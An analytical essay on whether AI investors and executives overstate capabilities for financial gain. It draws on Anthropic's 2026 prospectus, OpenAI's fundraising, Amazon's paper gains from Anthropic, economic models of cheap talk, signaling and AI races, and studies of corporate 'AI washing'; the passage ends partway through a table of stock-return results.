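# Do investors and executives overstate what AI can do, and does it harm safety?

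## Who gains when AI looks powerful

Investors and executives in artificial intelligence stand to gain or lose money depending on what other people believe about the technology. Shares in an AI company rise when buyers expect its systems to become more capable and fall when they doubt it. This raises the suspicion that investors and executives exaggerate what AI can do, and that the same financial incentives lead companies to rush products to market and weaken safety checks. Both suspicions apply most strongly to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Outsiders cannot see most of what these companies know about their own systems and depend on what the companies choose to disclose.

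Equity is ownership of a company, divided into shares. A company's valuation is its number of shares times the price of one share in the most recent sale, even if that sale covered only a small part of the company. For example, when Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, the base offering was 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion. In *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), the Associated Press called it the largest on record. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, had estimated from the company's filing that there were about 16.9 billion shares, so the buyers of less than 6% of the company set a price for the rest. The share price rose 17% on the first day, for a valuation of roughly $1.75 trillion.

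Before such a sale, US law requires the company to file a prospectus (Form S-1) with the Securities and Exchange Commission. False statements in it expose the company to legal liability, so a claim in a prospectus deserves more weight than the same claim in an interview. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit.

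### Spending first, earning later

A frontier developer signs contracts for chips and data centres years ahead, before it knows how much customers will pay for the models it trains on them. Revenue from current products covers part of the cost, and investors and lenders cover the rest because of what they expect from future models.

Anthropic took in $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026), and another $16.8 billion in the third quarter. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, gave $417 billion for future compute and infrastructure leases, presumably a narrower category. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic would need about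 twelve years of revenue to cover $800 billion, even if it spent nothing on salaries or other expenses. The commitments make sense only if revenue keeps growing fast, and that depends largely on better models.

Anthropic could still go without new investors for a good while. PitchBook (2026), writing before the prospectus came out, described $126.8 billion of capital deployed without any cumulative free cash flow, meaning cash left over after investment. Mowshowitz found from the prospectus that Anthropic had raised $141 billion, still held $131 billion, and had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. But it would struggle to honour all its contracts if customers and lenders stopped believing in the next model.

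OpenAI has had a harder time getting the valuation it wanted. In September 2026, investors offered money at a valuation of $1.2 trillion, while the company thought it was worth $1.5 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently ruled out a public listing that year (The Information, *OpenAI’s Next Round*). By early November, the company had reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*), after first seeking $1.4 trillion (Ehsan, 2026, *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*).

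Accounts of the total since then are second-hand and differ somewhat. 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) cites CNBC for its $15 billion figure. On December 2, Pritchard's *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (2026) cited the Financial Times in describing a $20 billion round that OpenAI had extended because it was not yet full. OpenAI has postponed its listing to 2027, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026), which also put the company's operating losses at nearly 24 times Anthropic's.

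SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, went public in June 2026. *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) describes it as the last company before Anthropic to list on a comparable scale. Google DeepMind belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, which has a large advertising business to draw on. Alphabet still turned to investors for AI money in 2026, when it planned to sell $80 billion of new equity, including $10 billion to Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway, according to Miami Herald's *Alphabet plans to raise $80B for AI goals, Berkshire to invest $10B*.

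### Founders, staff and funds

Anthropic's seven co-founders each hold about 240 million shares, or 1.4% of the company, by Lichtenberg's count. Each stake was worth about $20 billion at the offer price, and a $1 change in the share price raises or lowers a founder's wealth by about $240 million. Salaries are tiny by comparison. Gerut reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president, each earn $1.4 million a year. They also received stock grants in 2026 that began to pay out only when the company went public.

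Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stock. Sataua (2026) points out in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that the pledge is voluntary and that they can revoke it. Even if they keep it, they still have a reason to want a high share price, because it would give them more to donate.

Elon Musk's pay at SpaceX depends much more directly on the share price. In the months before its listing, SpaceX granted Musk 1.3 billion restricted shares in two awards. Both require the company to reach set market values. One also requires a human colony on Mars, and the other requires data centres in space. Gerut estimated that the awards could be worth $650 billion to $700 billion.

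Some executives have a small or indirect stake, so explaining an executive's optimism by their shareholding requires checking what they own. Altman told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that he held no equity in OpenAI. Leaders of Google DeepMind gain from AI mainly through Alphabet's shares, whose price also depends on search and advertising. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, has an interest in Anthropic's valuation because Amazon owns part of the company. They all still have reason to care how AI looks, because a reputation for leading the field brings recruits, customers and access to governments whether or not they own shares.

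Employees usually receive part of their pay in shares or in options to buy them. Shares in a private company have no open market, so staff sell them mostly through tender offers, which are arranged sales in which employees and early holders sell to investors or, in a buyback, to the company itself. Anthropic ran its first buyback for staff in May 2025, at a valuation of $61.5 billion, and let eligible employees sell up to a fifth of their holdings. The price in these sales usually follows the latest funding round. A researcher who publicly says the company's claims are too strong shortly before a sale may reduce the value of their own shares and their colleagues'.

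Venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies with other people's money, have an incentive to show gains early. A fund typically lasts ten years or more, but its managers want to raise the next one well before they have sold the first one's holdings. They therefore show prospective backers paper gains, which are increases in the value of stakes they still own. A funding round at a higher price produces such a gain immediately. Registered investment funds, which must publish their holdings, also revalue them every quarter. One such fund held an Anthropic stake valued at $134 million, about 18% of its assets, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors.

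Investors also talk about the companies they own. When GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, led a $30 billion round in Anthropic, it published a statement in which its head of private equity praised the company for "demonstrating breakthrough capabilities and setting a new standard for safety". The praise may well have been sincere, since GIC had just invested a great deal of money in the company, but the investment also meant that GIC stood to gain if others agreed.

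### Suppliers that are also shareholders

Chip and cloud companies sell computing power to frontier developers and also own shares in them or lend to them. People call this circular financing because a supplier puts money into a customer, which then spends much of its money with the supplier.

Amazon and Anthropic are the best-documented case. Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by June 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, between May 2026 and April 2036. Amazon has also offered Anthropic a credit facility, which becomes available as Amazon delivers the computing capacity it has promised.

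When new investors pay more for Anthropic's shares in a funding round, Amazon's profits rise because accounting rules require it to revalue its existing stake and record the increase as income. According to The Next Web's *Amazon's best quarter in years*, a round in early 2026 converted some of Amazon's loans to Anthropic into shares and raised the value of Amazon's $8 billion investment to more than $70 billion. Amazon (2026) reported the resulting gain in its first-quarter results and a much larger gain in its second-quarter results, published in July (Amazon, 2026).

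| Amazon, 2026 | Operating income | Non-operating gain, before tax | Net income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First quarter | $23.9 billion | $16.8 billion, from Anthropic | $30.3 billion |
| Second quarter | $27.5 billion | $53.4 billion, primarily from Anthropic | $62.6 billion |

Over the half-year, Amazon reported gains of about $70 billion from the rising price of its AI investments, chiefly in one company. That was more than the $51.4 billion in operating profit from its shops, advertising and cloud combined. The gains are before tax and net income is after it, so one cannot simply subtract the gains from net income.

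The same repricing that raised Amazon's profit also increased Anthropic's net loss. Of the $80.7 billion Anthropic lost in the half-year, $72.4 billion came from the rising value of convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) and similar obligations. Neither Amazon's profit nor Anthropic's loss proves whether AI is profitable.

Several facts make the loop somewhat less worrying. Amazon disclosed the gains, and analysts allowed for them. S&P Global (2026) judged that the Anthropic gain had inflated Amazon's earnings per share and recommended operating income as the cleaner measure. Anthropic also owes AWS about six times what Amazon had invested, so most of that money has to come from customers or other investors. Anthropic has many customers. According to Sacra, the five largest supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and none supplied more than 10%.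 Still, 48% of first-half revenue came through cloud providers' marketplaces, and Amazon and Google are both cloud providers and investors in Anthropic.

The loop gives Amazon several reasons to want Anthropic to look strong. A good reputation for Anthropic's models raises the value of Amazon's stake, helps sell AWS, and supports the case for Amazon's own building programme. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Jassy expected $220 billion of capital spending in 2026 and told investors that AWS would grow 40% in each of the next two years. The shares still fell 7% in after-hours trading. *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that third-quarter net income slipped 2.4% and that $42.4 billion more cash went out than came in over twelve months. Amazon attributed the fall in income mainly to a $9.5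 billion Anthropic gain that had raised the figure for the same quarter of 2025. That gain was on paper, so it provided no cash for data centres.

Other suppliers have gone further into lending. Broadcom, which designs AI chips, agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes instead of cash for chip rent. The interest, normally 9% a year, is added to the debt (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Google can make $30 billion of its funding conditional on Anthropic reaching revenue targets, which gives Anthropic a reason to increase sales quickly as well as to look impressive.

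### What counts as overstatement

From here on, "overstatement" means a claim about what an AI system does now, or will do by a date, that is stronger than the speaker's evidence supports at the time, even if the claim later comes true. A failed forecast is not an overstatement if the speaker had good grounds and gave honest odds. Overstatement is harder to prove than error because the speaker's evidence is often private.

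The subject of the claim also matters. Outsiders can test a claim about present abilities as soon as they have access to the model, but they can't test a forecast until its date arrives. A claim about the speed of progress depends heavily on the measure and starting point the speaker picks. Developers usually run most of the tests behind a safety claim themselves, and outsiders can seldom repeat them in full. GIC's sentence about Anthropic covers both ability and safety, and could be right about one and wrong about the other. Jassy's growth forecast is about sales, which can rise or disappoint for reasons that have little to do with what the models can do.

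People who distrust the industry's financial motives tend to claim that companies overstate capabilities, understate dangers, and release products too fast. Each of these claims can be true without the others. A company might describe a model's abilities accurately and still release it before finishing the tests. It might exaggerate both abilities and dangers, because a dangerous model sounds powerful. Or it might play down the danger while planning its business around AI that helps build better AI, as Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic did in its prospectus.

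Evidence for one of these claims can even weaken another. A hasty release is far more dangerous if the model is as capable as advertised. If the model is much weaker, buyers lose money, but a catastrophe is less likely. So showing that a company oversold its product does not show that it was reckless. The claims also require different evidence. One can show that a company overstated capability by comparing its claim with a test or a later outcome. To show that it understated a danger, one needs to know what its staff knew when it spoke. To show that it released a product hastily, one needs to know when the testing ended, when the product went out, and who wanted it sooner.

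## What economic theory predicts

Economists have studied for decades what people say when they know more than their listeners and gain by persuading them. Most of this work concerns job applicants, managers and stock analysts, but its assumptions fit AI developers fairly well, since developers know far more about their unreleased systems than investors do. The work gives fairly definite answers about who gains from exaggerating, when listeners see through it, and why speakers may continue even then. In a model of teams racing to build AI, how careful each team is depends on what it believes about its rivals, which links exaggeration to safety.

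### What a mistaken price is worth

If a firm is worth $100 billion but investors believe it is worth $110 billion, they will expect it to be worth $120 billion after it sells them $10 billion of new shares. Their $10 billion therefore buys one-twelfth of the firm, or about 8.3%. The firm is really worth $110 billion after the sale, so their stake is worth about $9.17 billion. The buyers have overpaid by about $0.83 billion, and the existing shareholders have gained that amount.

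The gain is much smaller than the $10 billion error in the price because it arises only on shares that change hands. If the firm sold nothing and the truth came out, the old holders' shares would fall by $10 billion, back to their true value. If the old holders instead sold $10 billion of their own shares at the inflated price, as staff do in tender offers, they would gain about $0.91 billion. A company that buys back its own shares has the opposite incentive, since the holders who stay gain when it pays too little.

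A small loss would also wipe out the gain. If the exaggeration later costs the firm more than about $0.91 billion (less than 1% of its value) in lawsuits, lost customers or departing staff, old shareholders who didn't sell would be worse off than if investors had known the truth all along. So exaggerating to raise money pays only if these costs are small or unlikely, or if they arrive after the people who benefit have sold.

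### When outsiders cannot check a claim

Economists call a statement cheap talk when making it does not directly affect the speaker's payoff. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains when such statements can be informative. In its example, a company must give a worker, Sally, either a demanding or an undemanding job, and only Sally knows her ability. If she would be miserable in the wrong job, she tells the truth and the company can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and nobody can monitor her performance, a low-ability Sally gets a payoff of 2 from that job and 1 from the other. She therefore claims high ability, just as a high-ability Sally would, and the company learns nothing from the claim.

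An AI developer raising money wants investors to think its models are strong whether or not they are. It has more reason to be honest when it sells a model to a bank that will rely on it every day, because the bank will find out and leave if the model can't do the work.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes the many situations that fall between these extremes. In its best-known example, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If that number is the strength of an AI model, the developer wants investors' estimate to be higher than the truth by a fixed amount, b. The developer can credibly say something vague, but it can't credibly state an exact number, because it would add b, investors would subtract b, it would add more to make up for that, and so on.

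With b at 0.1, the developer can divide the scale at 0.3 and call any model below that point "weak" and any model above it "strong". Investors who hear "weak" estimate 0.15, the middle of the lower range, and those who hear "strong" estimate 0.65. A developer at 0.3 wants an estimate of 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so it has no reason to prefer either word. A developer at 0.2 wants 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it says "weak". In general, the dividing point is 1/2 − 2b. It reaches zero when b is 0.25, and at that value or higher investors learn nothing from what the developer says. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, corrected mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist, and the theorem still holds.

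So when speakers' interests only partly match their listeners', we should expect vague praise, like the "breakthrough capabilities" that Singapore's sovereign wealth fund saw in Anthropic. Such praise may still carry some information, though not much.

Speakers can convey more if they do something costly. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed that the action has to cost weak speakers more than strong ones. In his example, less productive workers are worth 1 to an employer and productive workers are worth 2. A level y of education costs less productive workers y and productive workers y/2. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with education of at least y* and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers don't get the education if 1 > 2 − y*, and productive workers do if 2 − y*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold when y* is between 1 and 2, and employers can then tell the groups apart perfectly,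 even if the education teaches nothing.

Signaling can be wasteful. If half the workers are productive and nobody signals, everyone earns 1.5. If the required level of education is 1.5, productive workers earn 2 but spend 0.75 on education, which leaves them with 1.25, less than if nobody had signaled.

An AI developer could signal quality by opening its model to outside testers, much as workers do through education in Spence's theory, because a developer with a weak model has more to lose from the results. An expensive launch event would not work as a signal, since it costs every developer about the same. Huge contracts for computing power are harder to interpret. A developer that privately expects its next model to disappoint should be more reluctant to sign them, but much less so if outside investors would bear most of the loss.

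### Exaggeration that fools nobody

Lying usually has some downside for the liar, but rarely enough to deter everyone. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds this downside to Crawford and Sobel's model and makes it grow with the size of the lie. The downside can be a penalty after an audit, the work of falsifying figures, or a dislike of lying.

In the equilibria that Kartik studied, almost every speaker claims to be stronger than they are. Listeners expect this and discount the claims, so speakers do not systematically fool them. Listeners would also discount a truthful claim, and so underrate the speaker who made it. They can still work out how strong the weaker speakers are, because each inflates to a different level. But the scale of possible claims has an upper limit, so the strongest speakers end up making the same claims. This may be why it is so hard to rank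 companies that all say they have the best model.

Claims get closer to the truth as speakers have more to lose by lying. When they have almost nothing to lose, their claims become extremely inflated and many of them sound alike. Kartik gives the example of stock analysts, who tend to recommend a company's shares too warmly when their firms earn underwriting fees from it. But their careers also depend partly on being right.

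This makes it harder to interpret any finding that companies exaggerate. Almost everyone in Kartik's model overstates, but listeners correct for it because they know the speaker's motives and roughly how much the speaker loses by lying. Investors in a new technology have less information, so some may take claims at face value and overpay, like the buyers in the $100 billion firm example.

Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, found a similar trap for managers. In the model, a firm's earnings have a lasting part and a temporary part, and investors use this year's total to forecast future years. The manager can secretly raise this year's earnings by b, for example by skipping a good investment, but this lowers next year's earnings by c(b). Each additional dollar costs more than the last, because the manager gives up the least valuable projects first.

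The manager sells a fraction π of their shares at today's price and keeps the rest. Let r be the yearly return that investors require, and α the weight they put on this year's earnings when they forecast. An extra dollar of earnings is worth 1 to the manager directly, plus πα/r through the share price, because investors raise their forecast for every future year by α. The cost falls next year, on the shares the manager still holds, and is worth (1 − π)c′(b)/(1 + r) today, where c′(b) is what the last borrowed dollar costs next year. The manager keeps borrowing until the two sides are equal:

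c′(b) = [(1 + r) / (1 − π)] × [1 + πα/r]

A manager who never sells shares (π = 0) will give up at most 1 + r dollars next year for a dollar today, which is efficient. If r is 10%, π is 10% and α is 0.5, the manager will give up as much as $1.83 next year to show one more dollar this year, although the efficient limit is $1.10. This manager sells only a tenth of their shares but will reject investments that return 80%.

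Investors know this and subtract the expected b from reported earnings, so the share price is right on average. The manager still inflates earnings, because investors would subtract b from an honest report too and undervalue the firm. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. The usual reassurance that managers won't inflate earnings because they can't fool the market is therefore wrong.

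Stein's argument depends on outsiders not seeing managers cut an investment. He thought a new factory was too visible to sacrifice, but that managers could cut back on extra attention to clients, for example, without outsiders noticing. He did not discuss safety, but much safety work fits his assumption well. Investors can count a developer's data centres, but they can hardly tell whether its staff spent three weeks or six looking for dangerous behaviour in a model.

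In the model, needing outside money raises π, and so the pressure on a developer. Stein argued that a firm with plenty of cash can ignore its share price for longer. On that view, Anthropic, with its large cash reserves, had more freedom to do so in late 2026 than OpenAI, which was struggling to fill its funding round. But Anthropic's staff can now see the company's share price every day, and some will want to sell their shares.

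The other is α, which is low when current earnings are a poor guide to future earnings. With α at 0.1 instead of 0.5, the manager in the example gives up at most $1.34, not $1.83. Stein used this to explain why young biotechnology firms could spend heavily on research and still have high share prices. An AI developer may likewise have little reason to inflate its profits, but the same logic would lead it to inflate whatever investors do use to forecast, such as test scores, user numbers or revenue growth.

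### Shares that cost too much

Stein was partly arguing against Michael Jensen, an economist who had claimed in the 1980s that stock market pressure kept managers honest and efficient. In *Agency Costs of Overvalued Equity* (2004), written after Enron and many internet companies collapsed, Jensen was much more worried about how a high share price affects managers.

Jensen calls shares overvalued when the company cannot, except by luck, perform well enough to justify their price. Jensen compares overvaluation to heroin. It feels wonderful at first, because investors love the chief executive and capital is easy to get. Then the managers realise that they can't deliver the performance needed to justify the price. A chief executive who tells the board that the price should fall may lose the job. So managers use the company's expensive shares to buy other companies and keep growing, spend cheap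 capital on risky projects that look promising to investors, and may eventually turn to fraud. None of this creates real value, and much of it destroys value the company already had.

Jensen's main example is Enron, which he guesses was worth about $30 billion when its shares were worth $70 billion. The extra $40 billion would have disappeared anyway, but the managers destroyed the $30 billion as well by trying to defend it. At eToys, an internet shop, the chief executive's holdings reached $850 million on the first day of trading, and he told his finance chief that they would live to regret it. The company still built capacity for $500 million of sales. Sales peaked at $200 million, and it filed for bankruptcy protection 21 months after its first day on the market.

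Jensen also cites a comparison of 100 firms that had to correct their accounts with 100 that did not. Chief executives at the firms that made corrections held an average of $30.1 million in options that were already profitable to exercise, compared with $2.3 million at the others. This fits the theory, but options become more valuable whenever a share price rises, so the gap may partly reflect high share prices. Jensen also picked his cases knowing how they ended, and some companies do grow into prices that look absurd, which makes their managers' gambles look wise in hindsight.

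If Jensen is right, a developer whose valuation is justified only if its next model is much better has a reason to make bigger promises and perhaps to release the model early. Nobody can tell from the valuation alone whether a developer is in this position, because Jensen's test is whether its managers think they can deliver, and only they know that.

He puts his hope in boards of directors. In his view, they should talk the share price down when it gets too high and listen to short sellers, who borrow shares and sell them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. Short sellers have no public market for the shares of a private company like OpenAI, so its board would have to look for sceptics elsewhere.

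However, boards may not want to help. *Executive Compensation and Short-Termist Behaviour in Speculative Markets* (Bolton, Scheinkman and Xiong, 2006) models a market in which investors disagree and each share includes the chance to sell later to someone too optimistic. Suppose two groups of investors both think a share is worth $100 today, but next year each group will independently think it is worth either $80 or $120, with equal odds. A holder can keep the share or sell it to the other group, so next year it will be worth the higher of the two valuations to the holder. That will be $120 three times out of four and $80 otherwise, or $110 on average. Ignoring interest, investors will therefore pay up to $110 today for a share that both groups think is worth $100.

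The share price can stay high only if pessimists find it hard to bet against the share, since short selling would bring the price down. Current shareholders can then gain by giving managers pay that rewards the short-term price, even if the company's long-run value suffers. In Jensen's account, the managers and the board have failed the shareholders, but here they are doing what current shareholders want, at the expense of whoever buys the shares next. Closer supervision by shareholders would not help unless those shareholders plan to keep their shares.

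### How a boast could reduce safety

These models are all about money. Connecting them to safety requires an account of how rivals respond to each other's apparent strength. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) provides a simple one, in which teams compete to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, they don't care who wins, and if e is 1, they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

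Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can let it win and expect a payoff of s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. To win, the laggard must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which makes its expected payoff slightly less than s − Δ. The laggard has no reason to try as long as s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or s = 1 if Δ is larger than e. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

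With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.8. The laggard could win only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.4. Its expected payoff if the leader wins is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so it gains nothing by trying to win.

The paper assumes that the teams' information about each other is accurate, so an example in which the laggard exaggerates extends its model. Suppose the laggard exaggerates its capability and the leader believes it, so that the lead now appears to be only 0.1. The leader cuts its safety to 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 20% to 80%, although neither team has become more capable.

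The boast also hurts the laggard, whose expected payoff falls from 0.4 to 0.1. If the laggard cared only about the race, it would keep quiet, and it might even pretend to be further behind. A leader that believed it was ahead by 0.5 would choose full safety, and the laggard, really only 0.4 behind, could then win with a safety level just under 0.6. A laggard would therefore boast to impress people outside the race, such as investors, and the extra danger would be a side effect of raising money.

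A boast by the leader has the opposite effect. If its true lead is 0.1 but the laggard believes it is 0.4, the leader can keep its safety at 0.8 without the laggard trying to catch up. If both teams exaggerate by the same amount, the apparent gap stays the same and so does the leader's safety. Overstatement therefore makes this race more dangerous only if it makes the race look closer and rivals believe it. Rivals are harder to fool than most investors because they have the expertise to test each other's released products.

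Accurate information can also be dangerous. The table shows the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas assuming each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

| What the teams know | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own capability | 56% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

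Enmity raises the risk in every row, and more competitors usually do too. With enmity of 0.5 and public knowledge, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 42% to 67%. Financial stakes plausibly increase enmity, since a founder whose wealth is all in one company loses a lot if another company wins. Owning part of a rival, as Google does with Anthropic, should reduce enmity.

The model simplifies by assuming one race with one winner, in which every precaution slows a team down. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* objected that teams may need some kinds of safety for their AI to work in the real world at all. If so, cutting those precautions doesn't help a team win. The objection is strongest for reliability, which customers notice, and weaker for rare catastrophic failures, which may not appear until long after the sale.

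### Reasons to say less

Frontier developers return to investors often, so they have a reputation to protect and a reason to describe their AI accurately. Spence argues similarly that he has a reason to describe his own essay accurately if readers expect him to write more, whereas job seekers enter the market too rarely for reputation to matter much. Developers have less reason to be accurate if they may fail without the next funding round, or if their executives expect to sell their shares before anyone can check the claims.

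Legal liability increases the penalty for lying in Kartik's model, so it should reduce inflated claims. Liability applies much more readily to a prospectus than to a vague boast in an interview, so it may make companies vaguer as well as more honest. It can also discourage a company from writing down what it knows about a danger, which leads to the danger being understated.

Secrecy matters because rivals also hear what a developer tells investors in public. Farrell and Gibbons (1989) showed in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* that a second audience can keep a speaker honest. Suppose any developer gains 3 by persuading investors that its model is strong, but rivals who hear the claim cut their prices. The price cuts cost a strong developer 1 and a weak developer 4, because the weak one can't survive a price war. In private, both would tell investors that they are strong. In public, only the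 strong developer gains from saying so, and investors can believe it. But if rivals would copy whatever the strong developer reveals, that developer may prefer to say nothing, and investors will then underestimate it.

Customers who punish failures also discourage exaggeration, especially when they can leave easily. A company that promises an AI agent able to run an accounts department will have to deal with the errors if the agent can't do the job. This restrains claims about present products more than claims about what AI will do in five years, because customers can't demand their money back when a forecast is wrong.

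### Predictions that data could refute

If developers exaggerate in order to sell shares, their claims should go further beyond their evidence in the months before a funding round, a listing or a tender offer than at other times, and should be more restrained before a company buyback. Finding no such pattern across many sales would be strong evidence against the financial explanation. Companies also like to sell shares after good news, so researchers would have to compare the claims with test results, not just count the optimistic ones.

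Kartik's model implies that a company will make weaker claims where false ones would hurt it more. Its prospectus should therefore contain weaker claims than its executives' interviews about the same products in the same month. If the claims in both were equally strong and turned out to be right, the company was probably not exaggerating.

Stein's model implies that developers in need of money will first cut what investors can't see. He warned that accounts are poor evidence of this, because they don't show the cuts that matter most. Records of staff time and testing periods would be better evidence. Rising share prices after announcements of new investment wouldn't refute the model either. If managers approve only exceptionally profitable projects, investors should welcome each one, even while managers reject many others that were worth doing.

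If short-term pressure is a trap that owners would like to escape, as Stein argues, long-term shareholders should insist that executives hold their shares for years. If current owners profit from speculation, as Bolton and colleagues argue, they should prefer pay that rewards executives for the share price in the short term, particularly where short selling is difficult. *Short-Termist CEO Compensation in Speculative Markets* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2021) reports evidence for the speculative account, but from companies in general, not AI developers.

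The race model implies that a leading developer will do less safety work when a rival seems to be catching up and more when its lead grows. If testing stayed just as thorough while rivals closed in, that would be evidence against the model. The most informative case would be a rival's announcement that later proved exaggerated. If the leader had shortened its tests in response, the cause would be its mistaken belief about the rival's progress.

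## What studies of company disclosures found

Economists and accounting researchers have compared what thousands of companies say about AI with what those companies do, mostly by checking statements about AI investment ("AI talk") against staff and spending ("AI walk"). A firm that claims more AI use or investment than it has is said to be AI washing, and one that discloses less than it has is said to be AI hushing. Most of the firms use AI in some other business rather than build it, so the studies are a better test of the theory that companies exaggerate their AI than of any frontier developer.

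### Counting words and counting staff

*AI Washing* (Li, 2025) studied 721 US public companies from the start of 2016 to mid-2024, for a total of 20,135 firm-quarters (one company in one quarter). Li left out information and technology companies to focus on firms that invest in AI for their own operations rather than firms that sell it.

The talk comes from earnings calls, in which executives present quarterly results to investors and analysts. Li used only the prepared remarks, since managers choose those themselves. For each year, a program called Word2Vec, which places words with similar contexts close together, picked out the 100 terms closest to "AI". Li then gave the passages containing those terms to ChatGPT with a list of questions, and kept a passage only if the firm was currently investing in AI, was doing the work in-house and needed staff with AI skills. The measure is:

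talk = 100 × (AI terms, each weighted by its closeness to "AI") / (all words)

Walk is the percentage of a firm's jobs whose descriptions contain at least one of that year's AI terms. Li calculated it from employee résumés supplied by the data company Revelio Labs.

Most firms score very low on both of Li's measures, AI talk and AI jobs. The talk measure is zero in at least three quarters of the firm-quarters, and its standard deviation is only about five weighted AI terms per 10,000 words. On average, about 4 jobs in 1,000 count as AI jobs. Li's results therefore mostly concern the difference between saying nothing about in-house AI and saying a few sentences about it.

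Walk, measured by a firm's AI staff, seems to reflect real AI work. When firms had more AI staff, they later filed more AI patents, and other inventors cited those patents more. More talk about AI was associated with slightly fewer patents.

### Whether hiring follows the talk

Firms that talk more about AI employ more AI staff. Li compared firms within the same industry and quarter and found that one standard deviation more talk about AI was associated with 0.116 standard deviations more AI employment two years later. But large, well-funded firms do more of both, so we can't tell from this comparison whether a firm that starts talking about AI will then hire AI staff.

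When Li compared each firm with itself at other times, a method economists call firm fixed effects, the relationship between AI talk and later AI jobs disappeared. The coefficients for talk one to eight quarters earlier range from −0.004 to 0.005, and none differs significantly from zero. The estimates are fairly precise, since even at the top of their margins of error, one standard deviation more talk in a quarter would predict only about two extra AI jobs in a firm of 10,000 people.

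In the same test, companies' talk about AI did predict hiring before 2019, with coefficients of around 0.04 to 0.06 in most quarters. Li concludes that the gap between what companies say and what they do has grown, but I would be cautious about that conclusion.

The test requires two earlier years of talk about AI, so it can only use hiring data from 2018 onward. The pre-2019 result is therefore based on roughly one year of data.

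The comparison shows that a firm's statements about AI are a poor predictor of its later hiring. It can't establish that managers were lying, because some may have dropped a sincere plan or retrained staff whose résumés don't yet mention the training. The 2025 version also counted only statements about current investment, and a firm describing people it has already hired has no particular reason to hire more.

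In a newer poster version of *AI Washing*, Li instead counts plans for future in-house AI development, and still finds that talk doesn't predict hiring. A lack of hiring is stronger evidence of overstatement here, because the firm had announced a plan. Li found 246 cases up to mid-2022, mostly in manufacturing, in which a firm talked about such plans and then hired no AI staff for two years. That isn't many for 721 firms over six and a half years, though most calls contained no such talk.

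Other researchers have found more substance in what managers say. Jia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Corporate responses to generative AI*, report that most discussions of generative AI on calls after ChatGPT's release included some initiative. However, a manager's announcement of an initiative doesn't show that the company carried it out.

### What investors reward

Li also measured abnormal returns, which are a share's gains or losses relative to the market. The table gives the percentage-point change in these returns associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in talk or walk. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

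| Period | Talk | Further change if the firm had no AI staff over the next four quarters | Walk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three days around the earnings announcement | +0.25* | −0.13 | −0.32 |
| 180 trading days | +0.87* | −0.88 | +5.41 |
| 270 trading days | +1.47* | −2.04* | +24.18* |
| 360 trading days | +1.39 | −2.56* | +25.20* |

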